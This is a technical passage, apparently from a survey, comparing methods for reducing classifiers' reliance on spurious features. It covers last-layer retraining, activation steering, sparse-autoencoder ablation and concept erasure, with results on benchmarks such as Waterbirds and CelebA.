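DFR roughly matches group DRO on three benchmarks and trails it by three points on MultiNLI. Like group DRO, it lowers average accuracy: from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds, from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA, from 92.1% to 87.2% on CivilComments, and by less than a point on MultiNLI.

DFR can work even when the original network has low worst-group accuracy. One Waterbirds model, trained with a stronger penalty on its weights, scored 24.1% on this measure, and retraining its last layer raised that to 88.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues also used DFR to make ImageNet classifiers less reliant on backgrounds and textures.

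The comparison with group DRO is slightly unfair, because DFR fits its last layer to validation images that group DRO uses only for tuning. In the last two rows of the table, DFR loses this advantage because all its fitting data comes from the training set. In the fourth row, the last layer trains on images that the network has already seen, and the results are clearly worse on CelebA and CivilComments. A network that has memorised the few blond men in its training set produces different activations for them than for new blond men, so a last layer fitted to the memorised images does not suit new ones. In the fifth row, Kirichenko and colleagues kept the minority examples out of the network's training and used them only to fit the last layer. Results rose from 80.7% to 89.0% on CelebA and from 58.0% to 66.5% on CivilComments, even though the network had learned from less varied data. The minority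 examples seem to help more when they are used to fit the last layer than when they are used to train the rest of the network.

Retraining more of the network did not improve on retraining the last layer alone. When Kirichenko and colleagues reinitialised the last two layers and trained them on the balanced validation data, they got the same result on Waterbirds (93.1%) and a slightly lower one on CelebA (87.2%). Retraining every layer from scratch gave 35.6% and 77.8%. A few hundred images are enough to fit one linear layer but far too few to train a ResNet-50. Starting from ImageNet weights and fine-tuning the whole network on the same images gave 89.3% and 84.4%, still below DFR.

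The method of balancing the held-out data can also matter. On CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues got 67.7% when they kept all the validation data and drew from each group equally often, compared with 88.3% when they used balanced subsets. Other researchers have since reached 87.0% with equal draws and different training settings, so the balancing method is probably not the whole explanation.

### Getting by with fewer labels

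DFR needs far fewer group labels than group DRO, but it still requires annotating the spurious feature in the held-out set. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, tested how much of the benefit remains without those annotations. Starting from a group-balanced set, they gradually replaced the worst group with other examples of the same class. On CelebA, they went from 92 images per group to 23 blond men and 161 blond women, with the other two groups unchanged. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the first quarter of the worst-group data gave 67% of the total gain over ERM. This suggests that the last layer needs some counterexamples to the shortcut, but not a perfect balance.

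The simplest method without group labels is therefore to balance the classes and ignore the groups. The table compares it with the alternatives in the same experiments, including selective last-layer finetuning (SELF):

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM, no retraining | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| Last-layer retraining, no balancing | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
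| Last-layer retraining, class-balanced | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| SELF, random examples | 91.1 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 65.0 |
| SELF, misclassified examples | 92.6 | 83.0 | 62.7 | 72.2 |
| SELF, disagreement with an early-stopped model | 93.0 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 |
| DFR | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

*Worst-group accuracy, in per cent. The CivilComments figures are for the coarser version of the benchmark, so they are not comparable with those in the previous table.*

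Class-balanced retraining matches DFR on Waterbirds and comes close on CivilComments. In the Waterbirds validation set, each class already has equal numbers of land and water backgrounds, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. On CelebA, where blond men remain rare among blond people, class balancing leaves a gap of 13 points. MultiNLI's classes are already equal in size, so class balancing changes nothing.

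SELF tries to close these gaps by choosing held-out examples that are likely to come from minority groups. It compares two sets of outputs for each example x, f(x) and g(x), and keeps the n examples for which they differ most:

D = the set S of n examples that maximises Σ c(f(x), g(x)), summed over x in S

Here c is a measure of difference. In one version, f is the ERM model and g is the true label, so SELF picks the examples that the model gets most badly wrong. In another, g is a copy of the model saved partway through training, and SELF picks the examples on which the two models disagree. The remaining versions compare the true label with the early copy, or the ERM model with a copy that has parts of its last layer randomly switched off. SELF then continues training the existing last layer on D with the classes balanced, because a fresh layer would overfit such a small set.

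Choosing by disagreement requires no labels, so only the chosen examples have to be labeled. These made up less than 3% of the held-out set and in some cases numbered as few as 20. This version was also the most consistent, within about three points of DFR on every benchmark. Choosing the misclassified examples did better on MultiNLI but failed on CivilComments. There, unlike on the other benchmarks, worst-group accuracy falls during training, so the early copy relies on the shortcut less than the final one does. Disagreement can still pick out minority examples there, because it does not matter which copy is more biased. LaBonte and colleagues proved this for a simplified linear model.

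Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, avoid choosing examples altogether. They train a network on 80% of the training set with ERM, and then retrain the last layer on the other 20%, giving each example a weight that depends on how badly the network did on it:

μᵢ = β(yᵢ) exp(−γ pᵢ) / Σⱼ β(yⱼ) exp(−γ pⱼ)

In this formula, pᵢ is the probability that the ERM model gave to the correct label, β(y) is one divided by the number of examples in class y, and γ sets how strongly the example weights favour the model's mistakes. With γ = 0, the formula reduces to class balancing. The new layer is trained to minimise the weighted loss plus a penalty, λ‖φ − φ₀‖², which keeps the layer's weights φ close to the original weights φ₀. The penalty stops the layer from fitting the minority examples by getting worse on the rest.

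If γ = 4.4 on Waterbirds and the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 for a gull at sea and 0.05 for a gull in a forest, the second image counts exp(4.4 × 0.9), or about 52 times, as much as the first. At this setting, the four groups received 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight in the reweighting set, while their shares of the training images range from 1.2% to 73%.

Automatic feature reweighting can start from any ordinary ERM network because it uses the network's mistakes on held-out images, where even a fully trained model does badly on the minority groups. Just Train Twice, by contrast, needs a first model that stopped training early.

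Methods that need fewer group labels can still require some for tuning. Qiu and colleagues tuned γ and λ on validation data with group labels, and LaBonte and colleagues tuned SELF the same way. Only class-balanced retraining had no settings that required group labels.

### Where the gain comes from

LaBonte and colleagues also split the available data at random, trained a network on 95% with balanced classes, and retrained the last layer on the remaining 5%, again with balanced classes. This beat ordinary class-balanced training on all the data by up to 17 points, and it required no extra data and no group labels, even for tuning. They called it a "free lunch". It was unclear why retraining the last layer should help, since both parts of the split had the same imbalance between groups.

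Hill and colleagues first suspected neural collapse, in which the activations of all training examples in a class converge on the class average. The majority group dominates that average, so a final layer trained on collapsed activations would be biased towards that group. Activations for held-out images do not collapse this way. A new layer trained on them might therefore learn the boundary with the widest margin, which in some settings is also the best boundary for the worst-performing group.

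Neither half of this explanation held up when Hill and colleagues tested it. They measured collapse as the ratio of the spread of activations within classes to the spread between class averages, which should approach zero. The ratio did not approach zero on any of the four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual amount of training, and it was similar for training and held-out data. The retrained layer also had not reached the widest-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's margin did not predict its accuracy well either, with correlations ranging from −0.14 to 0.53.

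They then varied the group balance directly, setting the ratio of minority to majority examples at values from 0.05 to 1, separately for the network's training data and the held-out data, while keeping the total amount of data fixed. For a fair comparison, the ERM models also trained on the held-out examples. Retraining the last layer clearly helped only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and it hurt when they were worse balanced. A retrained layer scored about as well on the worst group as an ERM network trained at the same ratio. The correlation between their scores was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, about 0.8 on MultiNLI, and about 0.75 on CelebA.

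On this account, most of the gain LaBonte and colleagues saw from retraining the last layer came from a weak baseline. They had balanced the classes by upsampling, which is harmful on CelebA and CivilComments without early stopping. Fitting a linear layer to fixed activations does not have this problem, so the second stage corrected the harm from upsampling in the first. When Hill and colleagues left the classes unbalanced in both stages, retraining was no better than ERM on any of the benchmarks. Automatic feature reweighting also fits this account, since its weights bring the groups closer to balance without identifying them. It is less clear why splitting the training set also gave LaBonte and colleagues a gain on Waterbirds, where upsampling is less harmful.

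Retraining the last layer with balanced classes can bring a network trained with poor class balancing up to the level of the best class-balanced ERM model, so someone who has already trained a large network does not have to start again to correct the class balance.

Group balance does not fully explain how well last-layer retraining works. In the experiments with SELF on CivilComments, choosing misclassified comments raised the share of minority examples but scored 18 points below choosing comments at random. Many of the misclassified examples may be too hard for a linear layer. On MultiNLI, accuracy on the chosen examples was as low as 0% even after training on them. All of these methods also assume that ERM networks learn the core feature, but Hill and colleagues point out that nobody has a satisfactory theory of why they do.

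### When the last layer has too little to work with

The assumption fails if the network has not learned the core feature, as with the cars and trucks. It can also fail when there is too little training data. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained the Waterbirds network without ImageNet pretraining, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%. The 4,795 training images were too few for the network to learn what distinguishes the birds. On CelebA, which has 162,770 training images, DFR reached 85.0% without pretraining.

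A network pretrained on ImageNet and never fine-tuned on Waterbirds still reached 88.7% on Waterbirds with a new last layer. Much of DFR's success on this benchmark is therefore due to ImageNet, and DFR may not do as well in fields without a good pretrained network. On CelebA, ImageNet features alone gave 73.1%, 15 points less than with fine-tuning.

The network may also compute the core feature in an early layer and discard it before the last one. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, tried to recover such features by giving the final classifier access to every layer. They joined the activations of all layers into one vector and fitted a linear classifier to it on group-balanced data, with a penalty that pushes the weights of whole features to zero. They then trained a new classifier on only the features with the largest weights.

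In the same experiments, worst-group accuracy was higher than with DFR on CelebA (88.6% versus 86.0%) but lower on Waterbirds (90.9% versus 92.8%). It was also higher on HAM10000, a collection of skin images (69.7% versus 67.3%), but the standard deviations were about two points, so this difference may be noise. Most of the features that survived the selection came from late layers. On these datasets, earlier layers do not seem to contain much useful information that the last layer lacks. Hameed and colleagues did not test a case like the cars and trucks, in which the last layer is known to lack the core feature.

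### Medical images and mixed features

A higher worst-group score does not prove that the model has stopped relying on the shortcut. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC archive. In the training set, 46% of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones have a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them. They created the missing group by pasting patches onto malignant images in the validation and test sets.

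| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

*Accuracy, in per cent.*

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy under ERM, and DFR raised that group's accuracy by 21 points, from 64.4% to 85.8%. But after retraining, benign lesions without a patch have the lowest accuracy, at 77.7%. Worst-group accuracy usually means the lowest accuracy of any group under the model being evaluated, and by that definition it rose by only 13 points. More healthy people without a patch would also get a false alarm.

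They also used heatmaps to see which image regions each entry of the final activation responds to. Some entries responded only to the lesion and others only to the patch, and DFR had largely sorted these correctly. Other entries responded to the lesion when it was alone but switched to the patch when there was one. DFR kept some of these mixed entries and gave them large weights. A linear layer can change how much weight an entry gets, but it can't separate the entry's response to the lesion from its response to the patch.

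There are reasons to be cautious about this finding. The last layer adds up many entries, so the patch's effect on one may cancel its effect on another, and a heatmap of a single entry cannot show that. Le and colleagues caution that the heatmaps may be inaccurate and that their findings may not carry over to other datasets. They also had only 60 validation images per group, and DFR set 96% of the weights to zero, compared with 65% on Waterbirds. That leaves fewer entries whose effects could cancel out, and more data might have given a better result.

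The accuracies in the table also suggest that patches were not the main problem, because the ERM model missed about the same number of malignant lesions with patches as without. It should have missed more with patches if it had treated a patch as strong evidence that a lesion is benign. The low accuracy on both malignant groups may owe more to class imbalance, since the training set has 7.5 benign images for every malignant one. If so, balancing the data would make the model more likely to predict "malignant", which fits the drop in accuracy on benign lesions without a patch. After retraining, accuracy was higher with a patch in both classes. One possible reason is that all the patches on malignant images were pasted in to test for the original shortcut, and the new layer may have learned a new shortcut by distinguishing them from real patches.

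### Wrong labels in the held-out data

A more practical weakness of methods that look for a model's mistakes is that a correct prediction looks like a mistake when the label is wrong. In *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) flipped some of the class labels in the retraining data. With 10% flipped, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.8% to 7.6% for the version of SELF that picks misclassified examples. An ERM model confidently classifies a typical gull at sea as a waterbird, so if the image is labeled "landbird", its loss is among the highest in the set. SELF selects such images and trains the last layer to predict their wrong labels.

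Automatic feature reweighting probably shares this weakness, because a wrong label also produces a low pᵢ and therefore a large weight. The disagreement version of SELF should be less affected, since it chooses examples without using their labels, but Stromberg and colleagues did not test it. Balancing by known groups, as DFR does, was much more robust. With this method, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.3% to 89.5% when 10% of the labels were wrong and to 78.1% when 30% were wrong.

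Stromberg and colleagues propose cleaning the labels before retraining. For each held-out example, they find the examples with the most similar activations and replace its label with the majority label among them. Since the network already separates the classes fairly well, most of an example's neighbours belong to its own class, so the majority label corrects random errors. With this step, SELF scored 89.6% on Waterbirds at 10% label noise and 82.4% at 30%. On CelebA at 10% noise, cleaning raised its score from 60.5% to 73.0%, but with a standard deviation of 23 points between runs.

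How well cleaning works depends on the activations. If a class forms several clusters and a small one lies closer to the other class, the vote among neighbours can overwrite correct labels. A minority group is the kind of cluster at risk. Stromberg and colleagues saw signs of this on coloured digits, where they had to use fewer neighbours. They also assumed that the original network had trained on correct labels and that a clean validation set was available for tuning, but neither is certain when the labels are known to be unreliable.

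## How does steering a classifier's activations at inference time work?

Steering removes the background from the activation, whereas last-layer retraining changes the weight the classifier gives it. To steer, we need to estimate which direction in activation space corresponds to the background, usually by taking the difference between two average activations.

### From two averages to an edit

Suppose one runs the waterbirds in the training set through the network and records their activations at some layer. Let μ be the average for waterbirds on water and ν the average for waterbirds on land. The steering vector is

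v = μ − ν

Both averages come from waterbirds, so most of the information about the bird cancels out and v mainly reflects the background. Dividing v by its length gives a direction r of length one. One can then edit the activation x of a new image by subtracting a multiple of the steering vector, with α as the strength:

x′ = x − αv

The alternative is directional ablation along r, x′ = x − r (r · x).

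A toy example shows how ablation and subtraction differ. Suppose an activation has two entries, the first positive for waterbirds and the second positive for water backgrounds, and the classifier predicts "waterbird" when their sum is positive. If μ = (2, 3) and ν = (2, −1), then v = (0, 4) and r = (0, 1). A gull in a forest with x = (1.5, −2) scores −0.5, so it is misclassified. Ablation changes x to (1.5, 0), which scores 1.5 and is classified correctly. Subtracting half of v instead changes x to (1.5, −4) and lowers the score to −2.5, which makes the error worse. The same subtraction corrects the prediction for a landbird on water at (−1.5, 2), lowering its score from 0.5 to −1.5.

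This is a general limit on subtraction at the final layer, because

w · (x − αv) = w · x − α (w · v)

Every score moves by the same amount, as if one had changed the classifier's threshold. The edit can reduce errors in one minority group while increasing them in the other, but the score depends on the background as much as before. At earlier layers, the same shift can affect inputs differently because the rest of the network is nonlinear. Another solution is to shift only some inputs. *Representation Surgery* (2024) used a gender classifier with 96.8% accuracy and steered only the representations it assigned to one gender.

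A different weakness of ablation is that zero may not be a neutral value. If the component along r is about 7 for water and 3 for land, an activation with a component of zero is unlike anything the later layers received in training. Setting the component to a typical value instead requires estimating that value, as *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* points out. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), an early application to image classifiers, suppressing an artefact's direction made predictions for the target class depend more on the intended features, but did not always do so for the other class.

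### Choosing the layer, the token and the strength

Each layer yields its own steering vector, and theory gives little guidance on which to use. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that no single layer of a vision model is responsible for a shortcut. Earlier layers mostly encode the spurious feature, and later ones mostly lose the core feature.

In a ViT, one must also choose between the class token and the image patches. The class token is the natural source for the steering vector, since the final layer uses only that token, but the edit can be applied to all tokens. Adding or subtracting the vector also requires setting a strength, α, which ablation doesn't have. *SALVE* (2025), which steers a ResNet-18 away from predicting a chosen class, lets the user set the strength.

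In practice, people try the candidates on labelled validation data and keep the best. For language models, *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) similarly picks the layer by how well a linear classifier separates the examples there, checks the choice against validation accuracy, and then tunes the strength. Correcting a shortcut requires labels for the spurious feature, both to compute the two averages and to measure worst-group accuracy for each candidate. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* warns that such choices become unreliable when the validation set contains few minority examples. With a dozen layers to compare, a handful of images may determine which one scores best.

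### The main test on classifiers

Gupta and colleagues tested directional ablation on ViTs fine-tuned on Waterbirds, CelebA and UTKFace, and on BERT, a language model, fine-tuned on MultiNLI. UTKFace contains 20,000 face images, with gender as the label and age as the spurious feature. To compute each vector, they took one class and subtracted the average activation of its underrepresented group from that of its overrepresented group. On CelebA they used only the blond class.

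The paper compares two versions of the edit. "Single-layer" ablation computes a class-token vector at every layer, picks the one that works best on a validation set, and removes that direction at every layer and token, so the name is slightly misleading. "Full" ablation computes a separate direction for each layer and token and removes each one at the layer and token it came from. The paper's summary describes subtracting a bias vector, but its equations for both versions define ablations.

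| Dataset | Class used for the vector | ERM | Single-layer ablation | All-layer ablation | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird | 62.46 (89.43) | 75.9 (92.3) | 78.19 (93.18) | 91.4 (93.5) |
| | landbird | | 76.5 (94.1) | 83.95 (92.49) | |
| CelebA | blond | 47.8 (94.9) | 64.84 (94.15) | 62.22 (93.47) | 88.9 (92.9) |
| UTKFace | male | 74.3 (84.5) | 79.67 (88.20) | 50.98 (74.37) | 81.6 (85.9) |
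| | female | | 76.50 (86.09) | 47.11 (79.16) | |
| MultiNLI | contradiction | 47.8 (94.9) | 69.9 (79.7) | 77.67 (72.99) | 77.7 (81.4) |

*Worst-group accuracy, in per cent, with average accuracy in brackets.*

On Waterbirds, ablation raised worst-group accuracy by 13 to 21 points and also raised average accuracy. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points, while average accuracy fell by less than one point. These gains are large for a method that requires no training, but worst-group accuracy was still 7 to 16 points lower than with group DRO on Waterbirds and 24 points lower on CelebA.

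Whether to use single-layer or all-layer ablation can matter more than whether to steer at all. On UTKFace, single-layer ablation helped, but all-layer ablation lowered worst-group accuracy from 74.3% to about 50% and also reduced average accuracy. Gupta and colleagues do not explain the failure. Some of the many directions may also have carried information about gender, so that removing all of them damaged performance on the task. Gupta and colleagues recommend single-layer ablation as the better compromise, but on Waterbirds the all-layer version did better on the worst group with either class. Someone without labelled validation data would not know which version to use.

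The table's MultiNLI results are unreliable and are best left out of the comparison until they are corrected. The ERM figures, 47.8% and 94.9%, are identical to those for CelebA, so they are probably a copying error. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues got 65.7% on the worst group from ordinary training on MultiNLI. If the BERT model here started from a similar level, single-layer ablation gained about 4 points, not the 22 that the table implies. The all-layer result cannot be right either, because it puts the worst group at 77.67% and the average at 72.99%, and the worst group's accuracy cannot exceed the average. Perhaps someone swapped the two figures.

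The group DRO figures come from earlier work. On Waterbirds and CelebA they are for a ResNet-50, whereas Gupta and colleagues steered a ViT, so the gap between the two methods reflects the network as well as the remedy. The starting model also matters, since the best steered model on Waterbirds scored 83.95%, slightly below the 85.5% of a well-tuned ResNet-50 that Idrissi and colleagues trained with plain ERM. Gupta and colleagues don't report variation between runs or results for removing a random direction, which would show how much of the gain depends on finding the right one.

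The method still requires annotation. Gupta and colleagues computed their averages from groups in the training set, so they used the same kind of labels as group DRO. Computing an average probably takes fewer labelled examples than training does, but they did not test how few would be enough.

### Finding the direction from the model's mistakes

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* shows one way to do without group labels. It cuts images into patches and splits their activations into ten concepts per class, where a concept is a direction with a coefficient that cannot be negative. To find the spurious concepts for "waterbird", it takes the waterbirds that the model missed and the landbirds that it mistook for waterbirds. It then moves each activation one step in the direction that would correct the prediction, and checks which concepts switch on or off. A concept for sea backgrounds tends to switch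 on when the step corrects a missed waterbird, such as a gull in a forest, and off when it corrects a landbird on water. A concept for the bird itself changes less. The score of a concept is

S = ½ (E_FN + E_FP)

where E_FN is the net share of missed waterbirds for which the concept switches on, and E_FP is the net share of false waterbirds for which it switches off. At inference time, the method removes every concept that scores above 0.55 and rescales the activation to its original length.

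On Waterbirds, this raised the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 45.9% to 63.8%. Removing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%, so the choice of concepts mattered. On CelebA, accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%, but the random control, at 45.4%, had a standard error of 17.9 points, which is too large to support the same conclusion. The concepts removed on CelebA seem to represent hair length and shape more than gender.

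The method still needs class labels and enough mistakes to learn from. The threshold of 0.55 also came from checking concepts against known spurious features, including the backgrounds in Waterbirds, although the same threshold worked on CelebA.

### Switching off directions in a sparse autoencoder

Instead of looking for one direction for the background, one can first split the activation into many candidate directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as

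x = x₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(x) nⱼ + ε(x)

Here x₀ is a constant, each nⱼ is a learned direction of length one, and ε(x) is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training pushes most of the coefficients fⱼ(x) to zero for any one input. The aim is for each direction to stand for something recognisable, such as bamboo or open water. Switching off direction j means setting fⱼ(x) to zero. Unlike directional ablation, this has no effect on inputs where fⱼ(x) is already zero.

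Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, applied this to CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of short descriptions, so it needs no training on Waterbirds. Their autoencoders turn each 768-number activation into 49,152 coefficients. They split the training images by whether the spurious attribute A was present and, at each layer, selected the directions that were more active when it was:

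F = { j : mean of fⱼ over images with A > mean of fⱼ over images without A + τ }

This is again a difference of means, computed separately for each direction. Thresholds τ from 0.000001 to 1 were tested on validation data, and two were kept. The strict threshold gave the best combination of overall and worst-group accuracy. The relaxed threshold prioritized worst-group accuracy, allowing accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4%.

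| Edit | CelebA (predicting gender) | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.78 | 22.43 |
| Selected directions off, strict threshold | 81.11 | 24.61 |
| Selected directions off, relaxed threshold | 86.67 | 36.6 |
| Random directions off | 78.89 | 22.59 |
| Selected neurons off, no autoencoder | 80.56 | 22.43 |

*Worst-group accuracy, in per cent, at the best layer for each edit.*

The CelebA task reverses the usual one, with gender as the label and blond hair as the spurious feature, so these figures can't be compared with other CelebA results. The scores change in steps of 1/180, which matches the 180 blond men in the test set. If blond men are the worst group, the strict threshold corrected six photographs and the relaxed one sixteen. Joseph and colleagues report the best result from several autoencoders and twelve layers, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are. The random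 control was given as many tries, but its score barely changed.

On Waterbirds, steering with the strict threshold raised worst-group accuracy by only two points, to 24.61%. Overall accuracy with that autoencoder was 68.99%, almost the same as without any edit. The paper's main table lists an overall accuracy of 71.95% next to the gain, but that figure comes from a different autoencoder, which lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.65%. Even with the relaxed threshold, the classifier still got nearly two thirds of the worst group wrong.

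The selection rule may be part of the problem. Most birds on water in the training set are waterbirds, so a direction that responds to waterbirds will also be more active on water. The rule also selects directions for water and leaves those for land switched on.

The same technique worked better against typographic attacks, in which a word written on an image misleads CLIP about what the image shows. Here Joseph and colleagues compared images with copies that differed only in the added word, which isolates the spurious feature. Switching off 495 directions raised accuracy from 54% to 79% on one test set and by 4 to 6 points on two others. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell by 0.7 points.

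### Finding the directions with few labels

Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, got larger gains on networks fine-tuned for the task. They trained an autoencoder on the activations that enter the final layer. Using labelled validation images, they computed how strongly each coefficient correlates with the presence of the spurious feature, and set the 1% with the highest correlations to zero. The autoencoder rebuilds the activation from the remaining coefficients, and the original final layer classifies the result. The labelled images contain equal numbers from each group, so a direction that responds only to the bird should not correlate with the background.

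| Network and dataset | No edit | Directions off, 25 labels per group | Directions off, 200 labels per group | DFR, 25 labels per group | DFR, 200 labels per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 67.9 | 83.3 | 83.6 | 78.4 | 83.4 |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2 | 41.2 | 50.3 | 58.4 | 57.0 |
| ResNet-50, skin lesions | 33.5 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 20.6 | 73.0 |
| AlexNet, skin lesions | 38.6 | 52.8 | 58.9 | 47.0 | 66.1 |

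*Worst-group accuracy, in per cent.*

The skin lesion images are again from the ISIC archive, with coloured patches as the spurious feature. With a ResNet-50 and 25 labels per group, switching off directions clearly beat DFR, which did worse on the lesions than the unedited model. DFR fitted 2,048 weights to 100 images, whereas the steering method trains its autoencoder without group labels and uses them only to rank directions. Steering also reached 81.8% on Waterbirds with labels from a single class, using 50 waterbirds, half of them on land. With AlexNet, an older and weaker network, DFR did better on Waterbirds at every number of labels, and on the lesions once there were 100 labels per group.

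DFR may have been at a disadvantage in these experiments. It got 83.4% on Waterbirds with 800 images, while Kirichenko and colleagues reached 92.9% with balanced subsets of 532. This makes the slight lead of switching off directions at 200 labels per group less convincing than its advantage when labels are scarce.

Ahsan and colleagues also found that accuracy stayed roughly level until they had switched off more than 70% of the directions. They take this as a sign that the autoencoder separates spurious from core features cleanly. It could also mean that most directions are redundant for a two-class task, and the paper includes no test with random directions to tell these explanations apart.

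### How much depends on a single direction

An autoencoder trained again from a different random start learns different directions. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, asked whether switching off a direction in one autoencoder has the same effect as switching off its closest counterpart in another. The tests used the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. If δ is the change in the model's output from the first edit and δ′ the change from the second, the error is

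error = Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖²

with both sums over a set of images. Li counted the edits as equivalent if the error was at most 0.25. By this standard, 12% of the pairs matched at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with a smaller autoencoder. When Li shuffled the counterparts, no pair matched.

So the effects are not arbitrary, but many depend on the particular autoencoder. Similar directions can have different effects. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 most closely aligned pairs failed the test. Splitting does not seem to be the main reason, because fitting a combination of many directions in the second autoencoder to imitate the first edit produced only slightly more matches. Anyone who retrains an autoencoder should therefore reselect the directions and remeasure worst-group accuracy. However, Li did not study spurious features, and switching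 off a large set of directions may be more repeatable than switching off one.

Steering a single direction may also not be enough to change a prediction. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an image network to recognise 70 families of aircraft and chose eight directions that seemed to represent parts such as landing gear or cabin windows. Switching off any one of them across the whole image changed none of the predictions on the 50 images where it was most active. Blurring the region around the spot where the direction was most active changed 22% of the predictions, compared with 4.5% for a random region of the same size. The comparison is uneven because blurring removes everything in the region, and eight hand-picked directions are a small sample. Still, the result suggests that the evidence for a prediction is spread over many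 directions. Joseph and colleagues found that in CLIP, only 10–15% of directions in the deeper layers clearly affected the output, even at very high strength.

Removing part of the image avoids having to find every relevant direction. Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025) do this in a ViT in *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*. They group images with similar activations, identify the patches typical of the group that seems to contain the shortcut, and drop similar patches from each new image. The other patches keep their positions, and images without the shortcut stay almost unchanged. Kuhn and colleagues then retrain the last layer on the reduced images because this improved their results, so the method is not purely an edit at inference time.

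## How does concept removal work, and what does it guarantee?

Removing one direction from an activation often leaves the background predictable from other directions. Concept removal methods therefore aim for a checkable property called linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can predict the background from the edited activations better than a constant guess.

Most of these methods come from research on text, where the concept to remove is usually gender, but they apply equally to backgrounds in photographs. Below, x is an activation, y is the label (waterbird or landbird) and z is the concept to remove (water or land).

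### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations. Such a classifier is known as a probe. Call its weights w.
2. Remove the component of every activation along w: x′ = x − w (w · x) / (w · w). The probe now gives every input the same score.
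3. Train a new probe on the edited activations and repeat, until no probe does better than guessing the more common value.

Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, and the sequence is equivalent to multiplying x by a single matrix. To correct a classifier, one inserts this matrix before the final layer and refits that layer.

The test data were GloVe vectors, which represent words as lists of numbers. A linear classifier distinguished the most male-associated words from the most female-associated ones with 100% accuracy, and 35 rounds of INLP lowered this to 49.3%. But each round also deletes a dimension, along with any other information stored in it.

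A small example shows why one round is not enough. Suppose activations have two entries, the first of which is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The second is the first plus the background, where water counts as 1 and land as −1. A waterbird is at (1, 2) on water and (1, 0) on land, and a landbird is at (−1, 0) on water and (−1, −2) on land. If the four combinations of bird and background are equally common, the best probe for the background is w = (−1, 1), because the second entry minus the first is exactly the background.

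Removing that direction moves the pictures to (1.5, 1.5), (0.5, 0.5), (−0.5, −0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5). A new probe can still get three of the four backgrounds right. The second round removes the direction (1, 1), which puts every picture at (0, 0) and deletes the information about the bird as well. This happens because the best direction for predicting the background differs from the direction in which the background moves the activations. In this example, the background changes only the second entry.

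### Removal as a game

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, treat removal as a game between a probe and an eraser. The probe chooses weights w to make its loss small, and the eraser chooses a projection P, which removes k directions, to make that loss large:

min over w of max over P of Σᵢ ℓ(zᵢ, w · P xᵢ)

For linear regression, the exact solution to the game is to remove the direction of the covariance between activation and concept. In the four-picture example, this direction is the second entry, so one removal is enough and the first entry still encodes the bird.

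For classification there is no such formula, and searching over projections is hard because a weighted average of two projections is not usually a projection. The RLACE method therefore allows these averages during the search. It alternates gradient steps for the probe and the eraser, and after each round it replaces P with the nearest permitted average.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested RLACE on short biographies, using vectors from the language model BERT. A linear probe identified the person's gender from these vectors with 99.3% accuracy. Removing one direction with RLACE lowered the accuracy to 52.5%, about the same as always guessing the more common gender. Removing one direction with INLP lowered it only to 99.0%, and INLP had to remove about 100 directions to match RLACE's result.

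BERT was also fine-tuned against an adversary trained to predict gender. The adversary ended up close to chance, but a newly trained probe recovered gender with more than 99% accuracy. Testing removal therefore requires a new probe trained after the edit.

### Removing the difference of means

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, dispense with the probe. Their method, mean projection, takes the average activation μ of all pictures with water and the average ν of all pictures with land, and removes the direction between them:

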